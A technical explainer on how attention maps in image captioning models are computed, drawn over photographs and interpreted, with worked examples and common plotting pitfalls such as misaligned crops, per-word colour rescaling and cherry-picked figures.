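# Attention maps in image captioning models: how they are drawn and what they show

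## How a captioning model attends to an image

An image captioning model produces a sentence that describes a photograph. It usually has an encoder, which turns the image into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time. Some decoders use attention, which means they compute a new set of weights over the parts of the image before writing each word. Laying the weights for one word over the photograph as a grid produces an attention map, a heatmap that might be bright on the dog when the word is "dog". People often read this map as a record of where the model looked.

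Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built the captioner that made these maps familiar. Current systems instead use transformers, the type of network that *CaptionFool* (2026) describes as the state of the art for captioning. The older design is still instructive because it produces exactly one map per word. The transformer decoders in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) produce 32 per word, since each has four layers of eight parallel attention computations.

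### From the photograph to 196 vectors

Most earlier neural captioners compressed the whole photograph into a single vector taken from the top layer of an image-recognition network. This vector keeps the gist but loses detail that a richer caption might need. Its parts also don't correspond to places in the image, so a decoder cannot pick out one region.

Xu and colleagues took image features from a lower layer of the network. Their encoder is the 19-layer VGG network, a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which they left unchanged. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, layer after layer, and at intervals a pooling layer halves the width and height of the result. The input is a square of 224 × 224 pixels from the centre of the resized photograph. Four halvings reduce each side to 14, and at each of the 14 × 14 = 196 positions the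 network outputs 512 numbers.

Each such position is called a grid cell, and its 512 numbers are its feature vector, written a₁ for the first cell and a₁₉₆ for the last. These unlabelled numbers record how strongly various learned patterns are present around that position. The area that influences them is much larger than the 16 × 16 pixels directly under the cell.

### From the vectors to a word

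The decoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). Its hidden state, h, is a vector that carries information about the caption so far from one word to the next. At each step the decoder chooses one word from a vocabulary of 10,000, and attention determines the mixture of image features it receives for that choice.

The attention mechanism comes from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) wanted to avoid compressing a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, so they let the decoder use a new mix of the source words' vectors for each word of the translation. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human reference texts) on English-to-French test sentences from 17.82 to 26.75. Xu and colleagues adapted the method to captioning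 by replacing the source words with cells of a grid over the image.

For word number t, the model first gives every grid cell i a score:

eₜᵢ = v · tanh(W aᵢ + U hₜ₋₁)

W and U are matrices and v is a vector, all learned in training; tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Bahdanau and colleagues give this explicit formula. Xu and colleagues specify only that a small neural network computes the score from the feature vector and the previous hidden state.

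A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 over the cells:

αₜᵢ = exp(eₜᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₜₖ)

Finally the model adds up the feature vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The result is the context vector:

zₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ aᵢ

The LSTM updates its hidden state from the context vector, the previous word and the previous state. An output layer combines the new state with the context vector and the previous word, and assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary.

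The order of these steps matters for reading a map. The model computes the weights for "dog" before it has chosen "dog", using the state hₜ₋₁, which does not yet include the word just before it. In *Knowing When to Look*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) instead update the state with the latest word first, then compute the weights from the updated state. Captioners can therefore differ in how many of the earlier words influence each map.

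The training data doesn't mark which image region belongs to which word. Training raises the probability of the words in human-written captions, and Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) stress in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* that the attention weights get error signals only from this word loss. Training therefore adjusts the weights only to make the right words more probable.

### One step on a 2 × 2 grid

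Suppose, using invented numbers, that the encoder outputs four grid cells with two numbers each. The first number is high where there is fur, and the second is high where there is grass. W leaves the feature vectors unchanged, v is (3, 3), and the hidden state contributes U hₜ₋₁ = (0, 3).

For the top right cell, with feature vector (2, 0), the sum inside the tanh is (2, 3). Its tanh is (0.964, 0.995), and the score is 3 × 0.964 + 3 × 0.995 = 5.877. The same calculation gives the scores for the other cells.

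| Grid cell | Feature vector | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left: sky | (0, 0) | 2.985 | 19.8 | 0.033 |
| Top right: dog's head | (2, 0) | 5.877 | 356.8 | 0.601 |
| Bottom left: grass | (0, 2) | 3.000 | 20.1 | 0.034 |
| Bottom right: dog's legs in grass | (1, 1) | 5.283 | 196.9 | 0.332 |

The exponentials sum to 593.6, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The context vector is 0.601 × (2, 0) + 0.332 × (1, 1) + 0.034 × (0, 2) + 0.033 × (0, 0), or about (1.53, 0.40). A plain average of the four cells would be (0.75, 0.75). The decoder therefore receives a vector with a high fur value and a low grass value, which makes "dog" easy to predict.

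Now let the hidden state contribute (3, 0) instead, as it might a few words later. This pushes the first number of every cell into the range where tanh is almost flat, so the score now depends almost entirely on grass. The weights become 0.033, 0.034, 0.601 and 0.332 in the order of the table, the brightest cell is now the bare grass, and the context vector is (0.40, 1.53). The image and the learned numbers have not changed. Without the tanh, the hidden state would add the same amount to every cell's score, the softmax would cancel that amount, and every word of the caption would get an identical map.

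An attention weight is a cell's share of the mixture and doesn't show how much the cell adds to the context vector. The sky cell's feature vector is (0, 0), so even with a weight of 0.6 it would add nothing and would only leave less weight for the other cells.

### Soft and hard attention

The weighted sum above is soft attention, in which every cell contributes in proportion to its weight. Hard attention treats the same weights as probabilities, draws one cell at random and passes on only that cell's feature vector. In the example, a hard decoder would receive the vector for the dog's head, (2, 0), in about 60 draws out of 100, and the one for the bare grass in about 3. The average over many draws is (1.53, 0.40), the same as the soft context vector, and Xu and colleagues present soft attention as this expected value.

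Soft and hard attention differ more in training than in their formulas. Every step of soft attention is smooth, so backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how each learned number should change, can be applied through the attention weights. Hard attention draws one cell at random for each word, and backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw. Xu and colleagues therefore trained it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes draws more likely if they gave the human caption a higher probability. The resulting estimates are noisy, so the researchers subtracted a running average of past results, added a term based on the spread of the probabilities, and replaced the random draw with the soft average for half of the images.

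The heatmap also means something different in each version. Under soft attention, it shows how much each cell contributed to the mixture of features that entered the decoder. Under hard attention, a map of the weights shows each cell's probability of being selected, before one cell is drawn to supply all the attended features. Most later work on captioning maps concerns soft attention.

### The coverage penalty

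The softmax fixes the sum of the weights for each word. It puts no limit on the total that one grid cell collects over a whole caption, so a decoder could return to the same few cells for every word and ignore the rest of the photograph. To discourage this, Xu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss of the soft version:

λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ αₜᵢ)²

The inner sum is the total weight of cell i over all words of the caption, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the word loss. As written, the formula pushes each cell's total toward 1, but ordinary captions are too short to reach that. A ten-word caption has ten units of weight in total, so the 196 cells average about 0.05 each.

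The penalty rewards covering the whole image evenly. Multiplying out the square gives the number of cells, minus twice the number of words, plus the sum of the squared totals. The first two quantities are fixed for a given image and caption, so training can reduce only the sum of the squared totals, which is smallest when every cell has the same total.

Without λ, the penalty for a ten-word caption is 276 if all ten words put their full weight on one cell, 186 if each word puts its full weight on a different cell, and 176.5 if the words together cover the image evenly. Most of the reduction comes from not returning to the same place. Individual maps can stay fairly concentrated, because ten maps that each spread their weight evenly over a separate block of about twenty cells cover the image as well as ten completely flat ones.

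Later papers differ on how strictly the penalty constrains the model. *Action Recognition using Visual Attention* (2015), which reuses it for video, describes it as forcing the model to look at each region at some point. *Temporal Attention Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes it as soft encouragement and reports no gain over the baseline from using it. The milder description fits better, since training can leave some penalty in place in exchange for better word predictions. In captioning, Xu and colleagues observed better scores overall with the penalty and, in their impression, more descriptive captions.

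The penalty makes attention maps harder to interpret. Weight on an empty corner during "a" or "of" may be there only because the penalty pushes the model to give every region some attention over the course of the sentence. Before interpreting such a patch, it helps to check whether the model was trained with this term, and with what λ.

### What the 2015 paper claimed for its maps

Xu and colleagues enlarged and smoothed the maps, then laid them over the photographs. They concluded that the model learns alignments between words and image regions that "agree very strongly with human intuition". They also suggested looking at the maps for wrong captions to get an idea of why the model made the mistake.

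The evidence for both claims consists of examples. One figure collects cases of attention to the correct object, another collects mistakes, and the supplement has more of each. A figure that includes only successes cannot show how often the model succeeds. Bahdanau and colleagues had made nearly the same claim for translation, that the alignments agree well with intuition. Their evidence was also thin, but they had chosen three of their four printed alignments at random from test sentences of moderate length without unknown words, so failures at least had a chance to appear.

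The 2015 paper's table of measurements covers the captions, scored with BLEU and METEOR, which both compare a generated sentence with sentences that people wrote for the same photograph. On COCO, the largest of the three datasets, soft attention scored 24.3 on BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, and hard attention scored 25.0. The log-bilinear model, an earlier model without attention, also scored 24.3. The gap was clearer on METEOR, where soft attention scored 23.9 and hard attention 23.0, against 20.0 for the log-bilinear model. Xu and colleagues suspected that this gain was connected to their regularisation, including the coverage penalty, and to their use of features from a lower layer.

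None of these numbers measures the maps. Shuffling the cells of every map after the model had written its captions would leave BLEU and METEOR unchanged. Liu and colleagues pointed out a year later that the pictures were impressive but nobody had measured how often the weights fell on the right region.

### Three questions about one map

Suppose a caption contains "dog" and the attention map for that word is bright on the dog. A reader needs different evidence to learn where the weights fell, how much the image influenced the choice of word, and whether the word depended on the bright region.

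We can measure where the attention weights fell by comparing the map with the outline of the named object. This requires a photograph in which someone has marked the object and a rule for scoring the overlap. The comparison describes the map but doesn't show what the decoder did with the features it received.

An attention map cannot show how much the image counted, because the weights sum to 1 for every word. A model that computes attention at each step produces a map even for "of", which matches no region of a photograph. Lu and colleagues add that a decoder can predict some seemingly visual words from its knowledge of English, such as "sign" after "behind a red stop". Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) write in *Explain and Improve* that heatmaps in general have difficulty separating the contribution of the image from that of the words already written. To control how much the image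 counts, the soft version of the 2015 model scales the context vector by a gate between 0 and 1, but the heatmap does not show the gate's value.

Testing whether the word depended causally on the region requires an intervention, such as hiding the dog and running the model again.

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three families of models that answer questions about images. How concentrated the attention was had practically no correlation with whether the answer was correct (0.001 on 3,090 cases). Yet when the researchers masked the 30 per cent of image patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. The models needed those patches, even though a sharp map was no sign that an answer could be trusted. These are transformers of moderate size, so the figures do not carry over to an LSTM captioner,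 but the same distinction between how a map looks and how it affects the output applies there.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An attention map is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect, and faithful if it highlights what the model's output depended on.

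A map can be plausible or faithful without being both. If the decoder wrote "dog" mainly because the caption so far was "a man walking his", a map that highlights the dog is plausible but unfaithful. If the word came from the lead in the man's hand, a map that highlights the lead would look odd but be faithful. The 2015 claim about human intuition concerns plausibility. Using a map to diagnose mistakes, as Xu and colleagues proposed, requires it to be at least roughly faithful as well.

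Human approval does not test faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a fictional system. It highlights random content words of a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, but the highlighting would have no connection with how the model reached its decisions. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither people's ratings nor human-marked correct answers. By that standard, an attention map's overlap with a marked object measures plausibility, however the overlap is computed.

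The decoder multiplies the feature vectors by the attention weights to form the context vector for the current word, but image information also reaches the word by other routes. In the 2015 model, two small networks compute the decoder's initial state from the plain average of all 196 feature vectors, before any attention weight exists. The hidden state also carries traces of every earlier context vector, so a region showing a dog that was weighted heavily at the second word can influence the sixth, even if the map is then bright somewhere else. The decoder may also make little use of the context vector it has just received. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof, for attention as for any other method.

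Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. One can test this claim by erasing the parts marked as important and checking whether the output changes. Such tests rest on assumptions, for instance that the parts contribute independently of one another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests are proxies and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg would also assess how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a particular kind of input, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Every explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a gap between it and the model.

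## Drawing the map over the image

The decoder of the 2015 model outputs 196 attention weights for each word, but the heatmap in a published figure has tens of thousands of pixels. Whoever draws the heatmap must decide how to fill those pixels, where to place the heatmap on the photograph and how bright to make it. A wrong choice can shift the bright spot onto a neighbouring object, or produce a bright spot from weights that are almost equal.

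The outline below assumes soft attention and an encoder that cuts a square from the middle of the photograph.

```
words, weights = caption(photo)        # one row of 196 weights per word

scale = 256 / min(width, height)       # how the encoder resized the photo
side  = 224 / scale                    # the square it saw, in photo pixels
left  = (width  - side) / 2
top   = (height - side) / 2

peak  = largest value in weights       # one brightness scale for all words

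for word, row in zip(words, weights):
    check that row sums to 1
    grid = reshape(row, 14, 14)        # left to right, then top to bottom
    draw photo
    draw enlarge(grid) over x from left to left + side
                            y from top to top + side
         with darkest = 0, brightest = peak, partly transparent
    draw grid again beside the photo, as plain squares
    print word, largest value in row
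```

### Pairing each map with its word

At each step the decoder reads the previous word and computes the weights for the next one. A program that labels the weights with the word just read puts every map one word too early, so in "a brown dog" the map for "dog" appears under "brown". In *a-PyTorch-Tutorial-to-Image-Captioning*, a popular reimplementation of the 2015 model by the GitHub user sgrvinod, the drawing script *caption.py* avoids this by storing a dummy map for the marker that opens the caption, so each word and its map have the same index. The script then makes the dummy map fully transparent in the figure.

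Beam search complicates the pairing. A decoder that takes the most probable word at each step can't recover from a poor early choice. With beam search, it keeps several candidate captions, extends each with its most likely next words, and retains only the best few. This improves the captions. On test images, the tutorial's model has a BLEU-4 score of 30.28 with one candidate, 33.06 with three and 33.29 with five. But the candidates' ranking changes during the search, so each candidate's stored maps have to move with it.

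Suppose the program keeps two candidates, "a man riding" in slot 1 and "a dog running" in slot 2. At the next step, "a dog running on" becomes the best candidate and moves to slot 1. If the program copies the words but leaves the stored weights in place, slot 1 now pairs "running" with the map that the decoder computed for "riding". The map for "dog" is still correct, because both candidates began with "a" and the decoder computes the weights before it picks the word.

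*AdaptiveAttention*, the code that Lu and colleagues released with their paper, has an error in its beam search. When the search re-sorts the candidate captions, it reorders the earlier words and the decoder's state but not the earlier attention weights. Some of the maps it returns can therefore come from a caption that the search rejected. The code doesn't show whether this affected any printed figure. *caption.py* reorders the words and the weights together.

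Feeding the finished caption back into the decoder one word at a time and recording the weights again is a safeguard that works with any search method. Soft attention involves no random sampling, so this second run gives the weights that belong to the caption, provided that training-time randomness such as dropout is switched off.

The 2015 model chooses whole words, so each word has one map. Many newer models assemble words from pieces called tokens, and might write "snowboarder" as "snow", "board" and "er", with separate weights for each piece. Averaging the three maps gives a map that still sums to 1. Taking the highest value in each cell usually gives a larger total, so words with more pieces look brighter. The first piece's map is also worth viewing separately, because the decoder may predict a later piece such as "er" from the letters before it, with little information from the image.

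Lu and colleagues had a similar problem with two-word object names. For "teddy bear", they compare each word's map with the marked object and keep the better score, so a two-word name gets two attempts while "cat" gets one. For a figure, it is safer to choose the rule before looking at the maps and to state it in the legend.

### From a list to a grid

Software normally stores the grid row by row, so the first 14 weights are the top row of the image. Reading them column by column reflects the map across its diagonal. This error is easy to miss when the subject is in the middle of the photograph. A quick test is to set the 14th weight to 1 and all the others to 0, then run the drawing code. The bright square should appear in the top right corner; if it appears at the bottom left, the program has swapped rows and columns. The same test also exposes mistakes in cropping and placement.

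Some models add entries to the list that correspond to no place in the image. Lu and colleagues' model has a 7 × 7 grid but computes 50 weights per word, because one entry stands for what the decoder already knows from the text. This entry comes last in their paper's formula but first in *AdaptiveAttention*, where the drawing code keeps numbers 2 to 50. Someone who followed the paper and dropped the last entry would shift every cell one place to the right, with the end of each row wrapping to the next. The text entry would land in the top left corner, where it could look like strong attention to a patch of sky. Once the correct entry is removed, the remaining 49 weights add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the text entry's weight.

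### Enlarging the grid

The simplest method gives every pixel in a cell that cell's weight. On a 224 × 224 square, this produces blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. The result looks crude, but it adds no detail beyond the 196 weights, and the viewer can see how coarse the map is.

Bilinear interpolation places each weight at the centre of its cell and blends linearly between neighbouring centres. Lu and colleagues enlarge their maps this way, to 224 × 224 pixels. A single bright cell fades to zero at the centres of its neighbours, so the lit patch has four times the area of the cell. With a 7 × 7 grid, that patch is 64 pixels wide, more than a quarter of the image's width.

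Xu and colleagues enlarge the grid 16 times and then apply a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The blur imitates the large receptive field of a cell, meaning the area of the photograph that influences its features. Their paper doesn't give the width of the filter. *caption.py*, whose drawing function is adapted from their notebook, enlarges the grid 24 times and blurs it with a standard deviation (sigma) of 8 pixels. This is the default in *pyramid_expand*, the function it calls from the Python image library scikit-image. The default is always a third of a cell's width, so for 16-fold enlargement it would be 5.3 pixels. The function also interpolates linearly before it blurs. The tutorial's option to turn off smoothing still leaves an interpolated picture, so neither setting shows the plain cells.

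The width of the filter strongly affects the enlarged map. The table gives the values at the centres of five neighbouring cells after enlargement. The cells are in one row, well away from the border. Before enlargement, the second and fourth cells have a weight of 0.5 each, and every other cell in the grid has zero.

| Method | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
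| Repeating values | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Bilinear | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Bilinear, then Gaussian with sigma of ⅓ cell | 0.049 | 0.270 | 0.097 | 0.270 | 0.049 |
| Bilinear, then Gaussian with sigma of 1 cell | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.080 | 0.046 |

Repeating and interpolating give the same values at the cell centres and differ only between them. On the border of cells 2 and 3, the repeated map jumps from 0.5 to 0, while the interpolated map passes through 0.25. The narrow filter lowers both peaks by almost half and slightly brightens cells that had no weight. The wide filter merges the two peaks, so the brightest point lies on cell 3, which contributed nothing to the context vector. If the dog and the ball are in cells 2 and 4, this map highlights the grass between them.

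*AdaptiveAttention* also contains a commented-out line for bicubic enlargement. Bicubic interpolation fits curves instead of straight lines and can overshoot. Under a standard version of the formula, two adjacent cells of 0.40 with zeros on either side produce 0.45 at their shared border, which is higher than any weight in the grid, and values slightly below zero a little further out.

Interpolation routines also differ in where they put the outermost cells. The centre of a corner cell should sit half a cell in from the edges. Some routines can instead place it on the image corner and stretch the rest of the grid to fit, which moves the outer cells of a 7 × 7 grid by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image.

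Any detail finer than a grid cell comes from enlarging the map, including the round shape of the spot, its soft edge and any contour that seems to trace the dog's ear. A blurred map can still be reasonable, since a hard-edged square wrongly suggests that a cell's features depend only on the pixels beneath it. But using one filter width for the whole grid is a drawing choice, and the network's actual sensitivity to the pixels may have a different shape.

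In the tutorial, some of the map's apparent detail comes from resizing the encoder's features before the map is drawn. The encoder, ResNet-101, is a convolutional network that halves the image's height and width five times, so a 256 × 256 input produces an 8 × 8 grid. A pooling layer then resizes this grid to 14 × 14, so the decoder computes 196 weights over features from only 64 positions. Each column of the larger grid is either a copy of one of the original eight or an average of two neighbours, and the rows work the same way.

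### Undoing the resizing and cropping

The map covers only the part of the photograph that entered the network. Xu and colleagues shrink each photograph until its short side is 256 pixels, then cut out the central 224 × 224 pixels. *TorchVision Interpret*, a later tutorial for Captum, a library for explaining the outputs of neural networks, uses the same two steps, so the same limit applies beyond captioning.

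For a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high, resizing multiplies both sides by 256/480, or 0.533, giving about 341 × 256. The 224-pixel crop corresponds to 224/0.533 = 420 pixels in the original. The crop is centered, so it starts (640 − 420)/2 = 110 pixels from the left and (480 − 420)/2 = 30 pixels from the top. It runs from (110, 30) to (530, 450), and each cell of the 14 × 14 map covers 30 × 30 pixels. Rounding to whole pixels during preprocessing can move these edges by about one pixel.

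The square contains 176,400 of the photograph's 307,200 pixels, or 57 per cent. This share depends on the photograph's shape, and is 77 per cent for a square photograph and 43 per cent for a 16:9 widescreen one.

A common shortcut is to stretch the 14 × 14 grid over the whole photograph. Each cell then becomes 45.7 pixels wide and 34.3 high, and every part of the map except the centre moves outward.

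| Column of the grid | Pixels it describes | Where stretching puts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110–140 | 0–46 |
| 3 | 170–200 | 91–137 |
| 5 | 230–260 | 183–229 |
| 7 | 290–320 | 274–320 |
| 12 | 440–470 | 503–549 |
| 14 | 500–530 | 594–640 |

Only the four middle columns still overlap the pixels they describe, which leaves 140 of the 196 cells entirely in the wrong place. The vertical error is at most 30 pixels, but if the decoder put its weight on a dog's head in column 3, the stretched picture highlights whatever is 71 pixels further left, perhaps the person holding the lead. Anyone who then measures how much the highlighted area overlaps the marked dog would blame the model for a mistake in the plotting code.

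The error can also make a model look better than it is. An object at the left edge of the photograph, between pixels 0 and 110, never reached the encoder. If the caption names it anyway, the word must have come from elsewhere, such as the rest of the scene or common word patterns. A stretched map can still place a bright patch on the object.

Plotting software can put the map in the right place directly. The Matplotlib example *Layer images with alpha blending* explains that layered images can differ in pixel count if they share a coordinate system. The photograph can therefore keep its 640 × 480 pixels while the map covers x from 110 to 530 and y from 30 to 450. The margin outside the square should look different from a cell with low weight, because the model could not attend there. A thin frame around the square, for example, can mark the difference.

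The correction must match each model's preprocessing. *caption.py* squeezes the whole photograph into a 256 × 256 square without cropping, so the map covers the full picture and stretching the grid to 640 × 480 is correct. The tutorial displays the photograph and map as a square of 336 × 336 pixels, which keeps them aligned but makes the dog look narrower.

### Choosing a brightness scale

A uniform map, which ignores the image content, has a weight of 1/196, or about 0.0051, in every cell. If the weights for one word run from 0.0048 to 0.0056, the largest is only 10 per cent above the uniform value and the smallest 6 per cent below it. Twenty cells with the largest weight would together supply 11.2 per cent of the mixture, compared with 10.2 per cent under a uniform map. The decoder would therefore receive something very close to the plain average of the image.

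Many plotting programs stretch the values in a map to the full range of colours by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. If the weights run from 0.0048 to 0.0056, the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and the picture shows a bright patch on a black background, as if one region dominated. *caption.py* sets no colour limits, so Matplotlib rescales the map for each word separately. The map for "dog", with a peak of 0.20, and the map for "of", with a peak of 0.0056, therefore both contain a pure white spot.

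Legends sometimes add to the confusion. Aneja, Deshpande and Schwing state in the *Supplementary Material* to *Convolutional Image Captioning* that the darker regions of their overlays receive no attention. But a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, and when each map's scale is stretched separately, black marks only the smallest weight in that map. In the example above, the black cells have 86 per cent of the weight of the white ones.

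Dividing by the maximum without subtracting the minimum is less misleading. The near-uniform map then runs from 0.86 to 1 and looks almost evenly bright. Lu and colleagues scale their maps this way before thresholding them to locate objects. But each word's map still reaches full brightness, so the reader can't compare one word with another.

For captions, the better default is a single scale for all words, from zero to the largest weight in the caption. On a scale that ends at 0.20, the near-uniform map lies between 2.4 and 2.8 per cent of full brightness, so it appears as a plain dark square. Figures that compare several captions or models need the same limits throughout.

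On a shared scale, one word with a peak of 0.60 may make every other map look black. Printing the maximum under each map solves most of this problem, ideally with its multiple of the uniform value as well. A peak of 0.02 is four times the uniform value on a 14 × 14 grid, but no more than the uniform value on the 7 × 7 grid of Lu and colleagues. The printed maximum should come from the raw weights, because smoothing lowers peaks, as it did in the five-cell example, from 0.50 to 0.27. It also helps to put the raw grid, drawn as plain squares, next to the smoothed overlay, so that readers can check whether a spot in the picture corresponds to one cell, ten cells or a gap between two.

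### Colour and transparency

An overlay mixes the brightness of the map with the brightness of the photograph. *caption.py* draws the weights in grey, from black for low to white for high, with an opacity of 0.8, so each pixel of the figure is 80 per cent map and 20 per cent photograph. A white shirt with no weight comes out as bright as a black jacket at a quarter of the scale. At an opacity of 0.5, a white wall with no weight looks as bright as a black dog with the highest weight in the caption. The white drawn over high-weight areas also hides the object it is supposed to point out.

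Converting the photograph to grey and drawing the weights in a single colour reduces the problem, because the viewer can then read the weight from the strength of the colour. Making cells with low weights more transparent keeps the photograph legible. This works only if the opacity also follows the shared scale, because otherwise the maps are again stretched separately.

Rainbow colour maps add boundaries that are not in the attention weights. The widely used "jet" map runs from dark blue through cyan and yellow to dark red. Readers see the cyan and yellow bands as edges even where the weights change smoothly, and the highest weights look darker than the middling ones. Colour maps that become steadily lighter from one end to the other avoid both problems and remain readable when printed in grey. Maps with two contrasting colours around a pale middle suit quantities that can be positive or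 negative. Attention weights are never negative, so blue cells in such a map wrongly suggest evidence against the word, unless the map is centred on the uniform value, so that one colour means more than an equal share and the other means less.

### Drawing hard attention

With hard attention, a figure can show the map of the weights, drawn as for soft attention, or the one cell that the decoder selected. The selected cell may not be the one with the largest weight. In the 2 × 2 example of the previous section, the map peaks on the dog's head even in the four draws out of ten that select another cell.

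Xu and colleagues print soft and hard maps one above the other for a photograph that both models captioned identically, but they describe enlarging and blurring only for the soft model. Blurring a single cell always produces a round spot whose size depends on the filter. Next to a soft map, this spot looks like tightly focused attention, but a hard decoder selects exactly one cell at every step, even for a word like "of".

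An outline around the selected cell, without blur, shows the result of the sampling more accurately. The cell's probability should appear next to it, because cells selected with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01 otherwise look identical. Repeating the run a few times shows how much the selected cells vary, but the captions may also change, and a different caption needs its own set of maps.

### Choosing which maps to print

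Even well-drawn maps can mislead if someone picks only the ones that look convincing. Suppose the object named in the caption covers a fifth of each photograph, and a model puts its bright spot in a random place. The spot still lands on the object in about one photograph out of five, so 1,000 photographs would yield about 200 convincing maps, far more than anyone needs for a figure.

Showing failures as well as successes is an improvement, but it doesn't show how common failures are. Lu and colleagues fill two columns of a figure with successes and one with failures, but that ratio reflects only the layout. The page for *AdaptiveAttention* is more useful because it links to the results for more than 1,000 images, from which readers could draw their own sample.

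Choosing which words to show is a second selection. A ten-word caption has ten maps, and a figure that shows only the best one omits nine. Xu and colleagues underline a single word in each of their selected examples, so the viewer doesn't see the maps for the other words. Printing the maps for every word of a few captions takes the same space as printing one map for each of many captions, and it shows whether the map moves from word to word or stays in the same place. If there is room for only one word per caption, a fixed rule such as "the first noun that names a marked object" prevents the word from being chosen for how its map looks.

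The simplest way to choose the photographs is to pick them at random before looking at any map, and to state how many were picked. A small sample can't rule out a high failure rate. If three random maps all look right, as with the three randomly chosen alignments in the translation paper by Bahdanau and colleagues, the failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If twenty out of twenty look right, the limit falls to 14 per cent.

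## What one grid cell has seen

The feature vector for a bright square depends on far more of the photograph than the 16 × 16 pixels the square covers, so the square doesn't show exactly which pixels the model used. The encoder's layers determine how much more.

### The window behind a cell

Each output of a convolution or pooling layer depends on a small patch of the layer below. Tracing these patches back to the photograph gives the window of input pixels that makes up the cell's receptive field. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, give a rule for the width of this window:

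Rₖ = Rₖ₋₁ + (fₖ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ₋₁

Rₖ is the width of the window after layer k, starting from R₀ = 1, and fₖ is the width of that layer's filter. The strides s are how far the earlier layers move their filters at each step, and their product is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer below. A filter three positions wide reaches one position further on each side, so it widens the window by twice that distance.

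In VGG-19, every convolution is three positions wide with a stride of 1, and every pooling layer is two positions wide with a stride of 2.

| Block | Pixels between positions | Convolutions | Window after convolutions | Window after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 + 2 × 4 = 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 + 4 × 8 = 48 | 52 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 52 + 4 × 16 = 116 | 124 |
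| 5 | 16 | 4 | 124 + 4 × 32 = 252 | not used |

The 2015 captioner takes its features from the last convolution of block 5 in VGG-19, where the cells are 16 pixels apart and each depends on a window of the image 252 pixels wide. For VGG-16, *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists 196 pixels at the same point. VGG-19 has one more convolution in each of the last three blocks, and these widen the window by 8 + 16 + 32 = 56 pixels.

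The input is 224 pixels wide, so every window extends past the input's edge. The four cells in the middle of the grid can depend on every pixel of the input. A corner cell's window covers 134 × 134 pixels, or 36 per cent of the input, and the average over all 196 cells is 65 per cent. Even the windows of two cells in opposite corners share a square of 44 × 44 pixels. Xu and colleagues noted that the receptive fields were "highly overlapping", but their heatmaps don't show the overlap.

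The same problem affects image classifiers that justify a decision by highlighting a part of the image that resembles a stored example. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that in most such classifiers, every cell could depend on the whole image. The lowest average was for a VGG-19 encoder, where a cell could depend on about 70 per cent of the image.

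### Influence fades towards the edge

The window shows which pixels can affect a cell, but not how strongly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the central pixels affect the cell far more than the outer ones, because they can reach it by more routes. In a single row of pixels, with filters three wide and all weights equal, the five pixels in the window have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the cell after two layers. After three layers, the window has seven pixels, with 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes.

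With more layers, this pattern approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. For n layers with filters of width k and a stride of 1, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). The spread therefore grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full window grows linearly. Luo and colleagues call the central region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. Le and Borji use the same term for the full window, so a published figure may refer to either.

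Applying the formula layer by layer to VGG-19, with each layer's contribution scaled by the pixel distances in the table, gives a standard deviation of about 30 pixels. This estimate is rough because it assumes equal weights and treats max pooling as averaging. It implies that half of the influence on a cell comes from the central 64 × 64 pixels and 90 per cent from the central 118 × 118. The 16 × 16 pixels under the drawn square account for only about 4 per cent.

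Measurements on trained networks also show a central region much smaller than the full window. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label every pixel of street scenes. Its window was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and 150 afterwards. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) measured a standard deviation of about 60 pixels for ResNet-152, whose window is 1,451 pixels wide. That is nearly two of the network's 32-pixel cells, and the VGG-19 estimate is also nearly two cells.

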